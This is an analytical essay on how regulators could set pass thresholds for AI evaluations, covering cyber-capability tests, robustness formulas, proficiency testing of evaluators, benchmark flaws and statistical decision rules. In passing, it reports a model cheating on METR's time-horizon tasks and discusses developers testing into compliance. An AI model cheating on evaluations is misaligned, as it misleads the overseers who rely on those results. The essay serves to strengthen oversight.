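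Anterola and colleagues also estimated the harm by multiplying, for each type of attack, the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage from each success. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, give or take several hundred billion. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion to that. They compared this with $1 billion, a figure that California's SB 53 uses for a single catastrophic incident.

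They acknowledge that many of the inputs are their own guesses, and they do not base the threshold on the result. They say the threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because it marks the first time any model completed the attack. In clinical laboratory terms, this threshold is based on current practice, not on need.

The estimate also shows a gap in the test. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, none of which calls for a 32-step attack on a company's network. A model could pass with no completions and still greatly help fraudsters. The 73% depends on the choices built into the estimate, but even if the share were much smaller, the simulation would still leave some harm untested.

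The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run company's because it has no active defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the attacker starts with access. A model that completes the attack may therefore be unable to break into a defended network. A threshold of zero completed attacks mostly risks false fails, since a model that can't complete an attack on an undefended network on its own is unlikely to complete one on a defended network. But Claude Opus 4.6, which completed half the steps on average, would pass even though it might save a skilled attacker a lot of work.

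Events in April 2026 are a good argument for a shared minimum. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" under its own cyber threshold and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better in the simulation, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The proposed rule would have required both companies to act.

A fail would need a different consequence for models that anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, so the verdict would in effect decide whether the developer may publish the model. AISI found that the best downloadable model in its July tests, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 and so would still pass. It puts downloadable models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap held, a downloadable model would complete the attack before the end of 2026, though AISI doesn't predict this.

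The threshold may soon no longer distinguish between the leading closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since done best in the simulation, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Anterola and colleagues propose higher thresholds for models that find unknown software flaws by themselves or break into well-defended networks. Those are harder to set, because AI systems have already found hundreds of flaws in open-source software, which makes "more than zero" too low a threshold for finding flaws.

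### A threshold that starts from the provider's own claim

The law rarely says how well a safeguard has to work. The EU AI Act asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness in high-risk systems, which covers how well they hold up against errors and attacks. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn this phrase into a number with a formula:

threshold = the larger of *F* and (*B* − *d*).

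*B* is the level of robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation, and *d* is the largest drop from *B* that the provider declares tolerable. *F* is a floor, or minimum, taken from a published benchmark or an official standard. The system passes if the share of attacks it withstands is at least the threshold. Paul and Nandy want all three inputs recorded with their sources so that an assessor can dispute them.

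Suppose that the minimum is 90% and the tolerance is three percentage points.

| Provider's claim | Claim minus tolerance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 96% |
| 95% | 92% | 92% |
| 93% | 90% | 90% |
| 88% | 85% | 90% |

The formula holds providers to the performance they claim. If a company claims 95% and an update reduces its system to 91%, the system fails, even though 91% is above the minimum. This is useful for AI products, which can get worse without any change to the underlying model. In one of Paul and Nandy's case studies, a company regularly updated the documents that its advice chatbot consulted, and over six weeks the share of answers with invented facts rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.

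But the formula also penalises ambitious claims. A system that withstands 91% of attacks fails if its provider claimed 95% and passes if it claimed 93%. Any claim of 93% or less leads to the same threshold, so a cautious provider has good reason to claim no more than that unless customers reward a higher figure. It could also claim 95% and declare a tolerance of five points. Either way, only the minimum determines whether the system passes.

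A lot therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. If it is the score that most current systems achieve on a benchmark, most of them will pass, just as US laboratories passed under limits based on their own results. Many benchmarks also distinguish poorly between the best systems. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which the top models had very similar scores on 29. Developers can also train on public attacks, which may raise a system's score without making it safer against new ones.

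Whether a system passes can depend more on which attacks are tested than on the percentage it must block. Paul and Nandy tested a marketing system whose filter blocked 99.2% of plainly harmful outputs but only 66% of claims that were technically true yet misleading. With a minimum of 90%, the filter would pass the first set of tests and fail the second. A robustness threshold therefore has to specify the attacks as well as the percentage.

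A need-based minimum would start from how many failures the users can accept. Paul and Nandy's chatbot answers 12,000 questions a day. Suppose that 1% of those are attempts to get forbidden advice, and that the company and its regulator can accept one successful attempt a day. The filter then has to stop 119 of every 120 attempts, or about 99.2%. A minimum of 90% would allow 12 successes a day, so it would be about nine percentage points too low. Both the 1% and the one success a day are invented, but a company could measure the share of such attempts from its records, and a regulator could debate the acceptable number of successes in public.

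Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their numbers currently rest on expert judgement. An assessor can use their formula to see where that judgement enters.

### Stating the assumptions

Each of these thresholds depends on assumptions that the final score doesn't reveal. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers publish and defend these assumptions. A developer who says that a current model is safe because it did badly in tests is assuming that the evaluators thought of every important way the model could do harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail at the real one, and that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability.

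All three assumptions are doubtful for the cyber threshold. Its simulation leaves out fraud, a model that can't complete the attack alone may still help a person who can, and a larger budget might bring out more ability. The threshold is still useful, but these problems limit what a pass can show. A developer could accurately say that its model did not complete this attack within this budget, but it would have to defend the assumptions to claim that the model is no danger to companies' networks.

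Developers who want to predict the dangers of future models must also assume that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability does for someone to act. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can justify this assumption at present.

They would have outside experts review the justifications and would halt development where the experts found them inadequate. They think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify those about an AI that causes harm on its own. Applied strictly, their rule could stop much of the current work on the most advanced models. A regulator who doesn't want to go that far could still require the published list and the review, and refuse to treat a low score as evidence of safety where the assumptions are weak.

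This relies a good deal on the reviewers' judgement, and there are reasons to want that. AISI warns against reading a single benchmark result as a precise measure of ability. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting a model's abilities, its robustness and its developer's openness separately, because a combined score can hide a weakness in one of them. Gekker and colleagues assume in their example that experts will study the results before anyone decides on release.

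Judgement without a number, however, can be hard for outsiders to check, as Anthropic's biological thresholds illustrate. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer specifies in its policy which test results would cross these thresholds. Instead, the company has to make "a compelling argument" that the risk has not risen significantly. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that its upper threshold, read literally, describes help that "many models already" give. It said this reading did not match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the risks, but an outsider can't easily tell a sound reinterpretation from a convenient one when the same company writes the threshold, interprets it and announces the result.

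A regulator could combine a fixed threshold with reviewers' judgement. Reviewers could fail a model that meets the threshold if they found that the test had missed something important, but they could not pass a model that does not meet it. Some harmless models would then fail because the threshold was badly chosen. The regulator could correct the threshold for the next audit and publish the reasons, but the earlier verdict would stand.

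## Setting the threshold for an evaluation and those who run it

Reviewers can spot a badly chosen threshold by reading the reasons for it, but they can't tell from a low score how well the evaluators looked. A regulator who accepts low scores as grounds for a pass therefore needs to know how good the evaluators are at finding what is there.

### Missed abilities and false flags

Evaluators' detection rate, *s*, is the share of models with a given ability in which they find it. Their false-flag rate, *f*, is the share of models without the ability that they flag anyway. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the two rates should be reported together or not at all, because an auditor can reach perfect detection by flagging everything.

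Suppose that 200 models come up for evaluation and 20 of them have a dangerous ability.

| Detection rate | False-flag rate | Models cleared | Cleared models that have the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| 60% | 5% | 179 | 8 (4.5%) |
| 90% | 5% | 173 | 2 (1.2%) |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | – |

The evaluator in the first row never finds anything, so its clearance tells a buyer nothing new. More generally, a clearance multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by

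(1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*).

A regulator can use this to calculate what detection rate to require from the risk it will accept. If no more than 1% of cleared models may have the ability, and evaluators falsely flag 5% of models without it, they must detect at least 91% of the models that have it. If the regulator instead required 60% because evaluators now achieve that, most evaluators would qualify, but about one in 22 cleared models would have the ability.

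The required detection rate also depends on how common the ability is. If only one model in 100 had it, and an evaluator detected it 60% of the time, about 0.4% of the models the evaluator cleared would have the ability. As more models gain the ability, a clearance from the same evaluator becomes weaker evidence that a model lacks it.

Competent evaluators should also reach the same verdict on the same model. If they don't, a developer can hire the one most likely to pass it.

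### How a proficiency test for evaluators could work

A proficiency test for AI evaluators would use models whose abilities the organiser already knows. Some would have a particular ability that the organiser either trained into them or had already brought out with far more time and money than the evaluators will get. The others would be controls without the ability.

Clean controls are harder to prepare than models known to have the ability. An organiser can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to perform the task, but no number of failed attempts proves that the ability is absent. The safest controls are models so weak that nobody expects them to do the task, though these are also the easiest to recognise as controls. If an evaluator flags a control, the organiser should check the evidence before marking the flag wrong, since the model may have the ability after all.

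The organiser would then deliver the models under code names, mixed in with the evaluator's paid work, because evaluators who know that a job is a test will probably try harder than usual. Complete secrecy would be difficult, because evaluators normally deal with the developer and know whose model they have. Developers would have to cooperate by passing on the organiser's models as their own. In a weaker version, the organiser would tell evaluators that some of the year's jobs are tests without saying which.

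The grade should depend on what the evaluator puts in the final report. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish finding a fault from disclosing it, since a team may withhold a finding that would embarrass its employer or client. An evaluator that finds 90% of dangerous abilities and reports 90% of what it finds has a useful detection rate of 81%.

Each kind of ability needs its own required rate, because an average can hide a complete failure. If an audit tested equal numbers of cyber and biological abilities, an evaluator that found every cyber ability and no biological ones would score 50% overall. It would be an excellent choice for cyber evaluations but useless for biological ones.

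A test of this kind could also settle how long an evaluation should last. The organiser could give some evaluators 20 working days with a model and others four, the time SecureBio had with Astra. If the detection rate was 90% with 20 days and 60% with four, the regulator would have a reason other than custom to require more than four days. The same experiment would work for model access or computing budgets.

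### Independence and disclosure as substitutes

Regulators usually judge auditors by their independence and disclosures, because both are easier to check than skill. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system it audits, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Their provisional minimum for high-risk systems is 2 in each respect.

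Ghanem and Al-Bander also built a mathematical model of what such audits would find. In the model, an audit that just meets that minimum finds 45.8% of faults in its worst category. A company's own audit team, working with different technology and tamper-proof records, finds 51.6%, but it would miss the minimum because it answers to the company. These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, so they aren't evidence that internal teams do better, but they are a good reason not to treat an independence grade as a measure of skill. Ghanem and Al-Bander call their minimums placeholders and would set real ones by planting faults in AI systems and counting how many the auditors find.

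Disclosure is poor. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models for how fully they disclosed various kinds of contextual information, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, and practice may have improved since.

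Staufer and colleagues graded only what the reports disclosed, so a report that said nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, could get full marks for that item. Fuller disclosure would still make a proficiency result more useful. An evaluator that achieved a 90% detection rate with full access to a model may do much worse through a public interface, and readers can't allow for that unless the report says what access the evaluator had.

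### What researchers have measured so far

Certisyn, which sells verification infrastructure, published a proficiency study of its own checking instrument in September 2026. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe the study as 2,940 evaluations across 60 cases and four families of fault, with a minimum detection rate for each family. The company also ran 60 clean controls and got no false flags. Outsiders can rerun a sample of the checks with a single command.

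The study has the right design, since it plants known faults, includes clean controls and reports on each family separately. Its 2,940 evaluations average 49 per case, and repeated checks of the same case reveal little about new ones, so they provide less evidence than 2,940 separate cases would. Even if 60 independent controls produced no false flags, the true false-flag rate could be as high as about 5%. The company was testing its own product. The study did not measure audits of AI agents, and its planted faults did not include prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system.

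Another of the company's measurements shows how badly a reasonable-looking check can perform. The company monitored public web addresses and found 298 pages whose content had changed, but 294 of them were exactly the same length as before. A tool that looked for changes by comparing lengths would have run smoothly and produced plausible reports, but it would have caught only four of the 298 changes (1.3%).

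Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, using a second AI agent from the same model family, surfaces 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is the product of two guesses, a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches a fault the first one missed and a 60% chance that the team reports it. Other plausible guesses give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting the result as an expected rate for any real system.

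### Errors that the results don't reveal

Evaluators can also make mistakes that don't show in their results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented such mistakes that they made while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small open models. They edited the benchmark questions slightly and checked whether the score changed only when it should. A formatting change, for example, should not affect the score.

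In one case, the team changed how the answer options were labelled, but none of the edits reached the model. A check of the older code suggested that nearly all of them worked, but a different file did the scoring, and none took effect there. An auditor who saw only the results would have concluded that the score didn't depend on the labels.

Another program could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. On a test of stereotyping, the program treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct one. One model's score of 99% therefore looked like near-perfect fairness when the model had shown almost the strongest possible preference for stereotypes.

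The team introduced one error while fixing another. The new program looked for two words among the 50 most likely next words in the model's predictions. Usually neither was there, so the program defaulted to the more common answer. Li and colleagues noticed this only because they inspected individual outputs.

They then applied six quality checks to their ten results, each from one model on one benchmark. No result could reach the top grade, "confirmatory", because two of the six checks were still only proposals. Three results were ineligible because the method didn't suit the benchmark, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, and two failed a numerical check. The other two, both on a benchmark of truthfulness, passed every check in use. This is a single case study, so it doesn't show how often other auditors make such errors.

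Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every fault they find, including the wrong figure and how much the repair changed it. The log would be useful, but it can list only the faults somebody noticed. A proficiency test can reveal the others. If an organiser had sent the team a model known to be strongly biased, a fairness score of 99% would have exposed the reversed scoring at once.

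### One model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their results.

| Institute | School mathematics, first result | School mathematics, after debugging | Reading comprehension |
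|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| UK | – | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 |
| US | – | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics benchmark, the institutes' first results differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. If a regulator had passed only models scoring below 92%, this model would have passed on Singapore's score before the debugging and failed on its score afterwards.

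The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The US team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions it gave the model, while the other two teams used basic instructions. Nobody had made a mistake, but with a limit of 80%, the model would have passed in London and Singapore and failed in Washington. For a dangerous ability, the US result would deserve the most weight, because it is closest to what a determined user could get out of the model.

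The error margins don't include the differences between methods. The UK's ±0.4 covers chance variation within its own method, while the three methods' results differed by 9.4 points. An audit threshold therefore has to allow for variation between evaluators, which only joint testing or a proficiency scheme can measure.

Companies' published results have a similar problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, OpenAI reported scores on 477 of them, while Anthropic has generally used the full set since Claude 4. A model that solved 80% of the 477 might score from 76% to 81% on all 500.

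The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published guidance for outside evaluators called *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to refine their instructions on one set of questions and report results from another, to check automatic graders against human ones, and to keep full records of every run. These steps should remove some of the differences between institutes. The guidance doesn't cover tests of AI agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, the areas where an audit would need it most.

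It advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, to find out whether a provider is serving a degraded version of the model. This is sensible, but it could make evaluators less independent, because those who investigate only when their results disagree with the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. Blind cases would guard against this, since they have no published score.

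Agreement between evaluators isn't proof that they are right either. If two evaluators each miss a dangerous ability 10% of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is

0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which the combined verdicts of nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, both evaluators would miss the ability nearly 5% of the time. Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that the figure comes from judging AI outputs and may not apply to audits. But many evaluators now use AI models to grade answers and search records, so some shared blind spots are likely. A proficiency scheme that sent the same cases to several evaluators could measure how many they share.

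### When the test itself is faulty

Skilled evaluators can't make up for a test whose answer key contains errors. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, and judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

If 30% of an evaluation's tasks are broken, a model that can solve 80% of the sound tasks will score 56% if the broken ones reject every answer and 86% if they accept every answer. A threshold of 70% could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on how the tasks are broken, and neither verdict would reflect its ability. Removing the broken tasks helps, but the regulator then has to reset the threshold, because the old one was set for a different test.

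How auditors look for broken tasks also affects which flaws they find. In an earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Examining failures finds overly strict tests efficiently, but it rarely finds overly lax ones, because models pass those. Repairs based on such an audit will therefore mostly raise scores. Higher scores err on the side of caution when the test measures a dangerous ability, but they favor developers when a high score is good.

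A scoring rule can make a threshold unreliable even when every task is sound. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Sol three time horizons, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The horizon is shorter if those runs count as failures and longer if they count as successes.

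If a regulator required extra safeguards above 40 hours, a working week, the model would need those safeguards under the second and third figures but not the first. The largest figure is more than 20 times the smallest, so no reasonable safety margin could cover the difference. The regulator therefore has to decide before the test how to treat cheating.

Either simple rule has a drawback, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it can do the task. Counting the run as a failure could therefore clear a capable model. For dangerous abilities, it would be better to discard the result, close the loophole and repeat the test. The network's guidance suggests cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and scanning the records for cheating. The evaluator should also report the cheating separately, since a buyer would want to know about it whatever the score.

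### Overseeing clinical AI like a laboratory

Some specialists in medical AI want to borrow directly from laboratory regulation. In *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024) say they think the current rules for AI that helps doctors make decisions are insufficient to ensure that it is safe, effective and fair at the bedside. They propose a framework modelled on clinical laboratory regulation, which involves both the federal government and individual hospitals. They also draw a warning from laboratory regulation that the balance between safety and innovation is fragile. Jackson and colleagues also proposed CLIA, the US laboratory law, as a model in 2024.

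The comparison works well for a tool with one narrow use. An organiser could send hospitals a set of eye photographs that specialists had already graded, for each hospital to run through its own copy of the screening software. This would reveal an outdated version or a wrong setting, which product approval can't. It wouldn't show whether a hospital's staff take blurred photographs, because the organiser supplies the images.

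Laboratory programmes take the participants' average as the correct answer. The organiser could not do this, because hospitals with the same software would all make the same mistakes. The correct answers have to come from specialists or from what later happened to the patients.

The comparison is weaker for general-purpose models, mainly because there is no agreed target value. A chemist can establish how much albumin a sample contains, but nobody can look up how much a model would help an attacker. An organiser can get round this by training a known ability into a model, but that ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training. Laboratory organisers have the same problem with processed blood, but they can compare it with fresh blood. Until someone makes a similar comparison for AI, a detection rate on specially prepared models is only a rough guide to performance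 on real ones.

There are also few evaluators. More than 36,000 US laboratories take proficiency tests, so the scheme can suspend some and patients can go elsewhere. If only three organisations can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, suspending one removes a third of the capacity, so the regulator will be reluctant to do it. Suspending an evaluator only for the kind of test it failed would limit the damage, as it does for laboratories. With so few participants, the organiser also can't use their average as a target, and has to give each evaluator many cases to learn how well it performs.

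Finally, the samples can leak. A laboratory uses up its blood sample, whereas a test question can be copied, and a developer may train on it by accident or on purpose. The network's guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. In a proficiency test, evaluators could also tell each other which code-named model has a planted ability, and finding it would then no longer be evidence of skill. The organiser would need new models for each round, and preparing them could cost far more than preparing blood.

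Proficiency testing for general models is still useful despite these problems. If an evaluator misses an ability that someone planted for it to find, that is a good reason not to trust its clearances. A high detection rate is weaker evidence that its clearances can be trusted, because real cases may be harder to detect than planted ones.

### Evaluations in place of standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object to the way AI policy uses evaluations. They define a standard as an agreed way of carrying out a technical process, which experts have developed and a recognised body has usually approved. In other industries, people agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. In AI, they argue, the evaluations came first and have taken the place of standards that nobody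 agreed on.

Some critics think that letting companies create and choose their own evaluations gives them power they haven't earned. New benchmarks appear constantly and there is little agreement on which to use, so a company can choose those that suit it. A company that creates an evaluation on child safety or elections also presents itself as an expert on the subject. Decisions about whose safety matters and which harms count then look like technical details. On this view, a pass threshold on a company's benchmark would give those decisions the force of law, and a certificate for the evaluators would only make the result look more scientific.

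This objection is strong against any threshold that starts from whatever benchmark is available. It is weaker against a threshold that starts from a harm and a publicly stated level of acceptable risk, because the agreement then comes before the test. Abdu and Jacobs accept that governance by evaluation is not itself the problem, but they want meaningful standards to come before evaluations, and they want the procedures for both to represent the public interest. A required detection rate fits that order, because someone has to state what evaluators must find before anyone can count how often they find it. If an outside body prepared the cases, this requirement would also move some power away from developers.

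But a public process doesn't guarantee a good threshold. The US laboratory regulator consulted the public, but its final limits still depended mainly on what laboratories could already do. Abdu and Jacobs themselves doubt that making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, and note that industry has often had outsized influence on standards bodies too.

Their objection applies most directly to the choice of cases. If a proficiency scheme plants cyber and biological abilities but never a tendency to discriminate, evaluators will focus on finding the first two, and the public may assume a certificate covers all three. The organiser has to keep the individual cases secret, but it could publish the list of harms they cover and take comments on it before building any cases.

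## Choosing the number of tests and the decision rule

After choosing what to test for, a regulator has to decide how many items to include and which results will pass. A pass mark of 90% means little without the number of items. Suppose a system that answers correctly 90% of the time is good enough for its users, and one that answers correctly 85% of the time is not. With 30 items, the weaker system has a 32% chance of scoring at least 90%. That chance falls to about 10% with 100 items and less than 0.1% with 500.

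The 90% and 85% are true rates, meaning the share of items each system would get right on an unlimited supply of similar items. An auditor sees only a score on a limited number of items. A score of 90 out of 100 is compatible with any true rate from about 82% to 95%.

### The chance of passing

A regulator can see what a rule does by plotting the chance of passing against the true rate. If the items are independent, a system with true rate *p* scores exactly *k* out of 100 with probability

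C(100, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>100 − *k*</sup>,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items it gets right. Adding up this expression for every score from 90 to 100 gives the chance of passing with a mark of 90.

| True rate | Chance of passing, mark of 90 | Chance of passing, mark of 92 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 85% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 88% | 33% | 14% |
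| 90% | 58% | 32% |
| 92% | 82% | 59% |
| 95% | 99% | 94% |

A system's chance of passing a test rises gradually with its true rate, whereas an ideal test would pass every system above the required level and none below it. A system whose true rate equals the pass mark passes about half the time, however long the test is.

If the regulator wants the 85% system to pass less than 5% of the time, the pass mark has to be 92, because that system would pass 5.5% of the time with a mark of 91. A mark of 92 fails 68% of systems with a true rate of 90%, even though they are good enough, and 6% of systems with a true rate of 95%.

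Measurement specialists call the distance between the required level and the pass mark a guard band. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) uses one for a system tested underground. It caps one kind of error at 27.9%, half the rate of random guessing.

A longer test can reduce both errors. With 500 items and a pass mark of 439, the 85% system passes less than 5% of the time and the 90% system fails less than 5% of the time. This pass mark is 87.8%, lower than on the short test, but the longer test distinguishes the two systems much better.

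Evaluators may have fewer items for the final result than they think. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the items to tune the instructions and settings and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. A benchmark of 100 items leaves at most 30 for that result, and with a 90% pass mark, the weak system again has a 32% chance of passing.

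### Tests that allow no failures

For serious failures, a regulator may want to pass only systems that never fail in the test. Let *p* now be the true failure rate. The chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the test must be long enough that a system failing at that rate would get through it at most 5% of the time:

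(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a failure rate of 1%, *n* must be at least 299, and for 0.1%, at least 2,995. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the minimum *n* is roughly 3/*p* for small *p*. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete the UK institute's simulated cyberattack in ten attempts. By the same arithmetic, this shows with 95% confidence only that its success rate was below about 26%.

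In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared these requirements with eight widely used safety test suites. Seven have enough prompts to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to rule out a 0.1% rate. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a popular suite of 520 prompts. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent prompts. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

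Allowing no failures requires the fewest trials, but it often rejects good systems. A system with a 0.1% failure rate, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If the regulator instead runs 628 trials and allows two failures, it has the same protection against a 1% failure rate but rejects the good system less than 3% of the time.

The regulator has to choose the number of trials and the number of allowed failures before testing starts. Allowing no failures requires 299 trials, and allowing one requires 473. If a tester runs 299 trials, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473, a system with a 1% failure rate gets a second chance to pass, and its total probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

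### Retesting until something passes

On a 100-item test with a pass mark of 90, a system with a true accuracy of 85% has a 10% chance of passing. If it can take three independent tests and needs to pass only one, its chance rises to 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27%. With ten tests, it rises to 65%.

BioPharm International describes drug manufacturers who tested a batch repeatedly until one sample met the specification and then accepted the batch on that result, a practice known as "testing into compliance". An AI developer can do the same by rerunning the same test items, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Chandrahas (2026) notes in *evalci* that a model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. A developer could also submit several versions of a model and release whichever one passed.

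Rules agreed in advance can prevent most of this. The auditor should register the number of items, the pass mark, the model's settings and the permitted number of attempts. In the network's version of preregistration, evaluators review and approve the plan, including a draft of the report, before setting up the model for testing.

The decision rule should account for every attempt. If the auditor combines three attempts into one test of 300 items with a pass mark of 270, the weak system's chance of passing falls below 1%. If the regulator allows three separate attempts instead, it can raise the pass mark to 93 (out of 100) on each, which keeps the weak system's chance of passing at least once at 3.6%. A 90% system would then pass at least once about half the time.

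The auditor should discard a run only for a fault that would also have voided a passing run, such as a server crash, and should publish the number of discarded runs. A developer that improves a system after it fails should get another test, but on new items, because the developer may have fitted the system to the old ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that similarly withholds its test data from models before they are tested, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

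Stopping early is also a kind of retesting. If the tester checks the score after 20 items and stops when it is at least 90%, the 85% system passes at that point 40% of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that lets auditors check as often as they like. The method treats the test as a series of bets. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains these as bets against a claim in a game that is fair if the claim is true.

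Suppose an auditor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a system's true accuracy is 85% or lower. Each right answer multiplies the money by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and each wrong answer cuts it to a third. If the true accuracy is 85%, these bets are fair, so the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can pass the system as soon as the money reaches that amount, which takes 27 right answers in a row, or 37 right answers if there is also one mistake. A system with a true accuracy of 95% reaches $20 after about 60 items on average. One with a true accuracy of 90% tends to lose money, so these bets suit only a developer who expects a high score.

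### Related items, faulty graders and persistent attackers

The calculations so far assume independent items, but many items in a benchmark are variations on the same question. As Kaur explains, if the items come in groups of *m* and the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* items carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 100 items are worth about 53. The 85% system's chance of reaching 90 rises from 10% to about 18%, and even a mark of 92 lets it through about 9% of the time.

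Running the same item several times has a similar effect. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents, ran each scenario three times and found 16 statistically significant differences. With only one run of each scenario, 13 remained significant. Reports do not always allow this kind of check. Kaur cites a report on Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. Readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

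Grader errors can do more damage than related items. Suppose an AI grader catches only 60% of wrong answers and never marks a right one wrong. The 85% system then appears wrong 9% of the time instead of 15%, and its chance of scoring at least 90 rises from 10% to 71%. Doubling the number of items would raise that chance further, because the system's apparent rate of 91% is above the 90% threshold.

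Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct the pass mark instead. If *α* is the highest acceptable failure rate, *t* the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of right answers it marks wrong, the equivalent limit on the failures it reports is

*f* + (*t* − *f*) × *α*.

With a limit of 15%, this grader's equivalent limit is 9%. The auditor estimates *t* and *f* by comparing the grader with people on a small sample, so Feng and colleagues lower the limit further to allow for errors in those estimates. If people check 100 answers and 15 of them are wrong, the limit falls to about 5.8%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 9.7%, even if the AI then grades 10,000 more. At this point, having people check more answers would help far more than running more items.

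Attackers are harder to account for because they don't pick prompts at random. They learn from each failure and reuse whatever works. Kaur therefore counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often the same method succeeds against safe and unsafe models. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failed campaign divides those odds by only 1.5. An auditor can measure the success rate against unsafe models by trying the method on models already known to be unsafe, as a proficiency test for evaluators would do.

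Zhou and colleagues point out that finding one group of cases on which a system does badly proves a weakness, but passing a set of targeted tests proves robustness only if the auditor's method would have found any existing weakness.

### Requiring several tests at once

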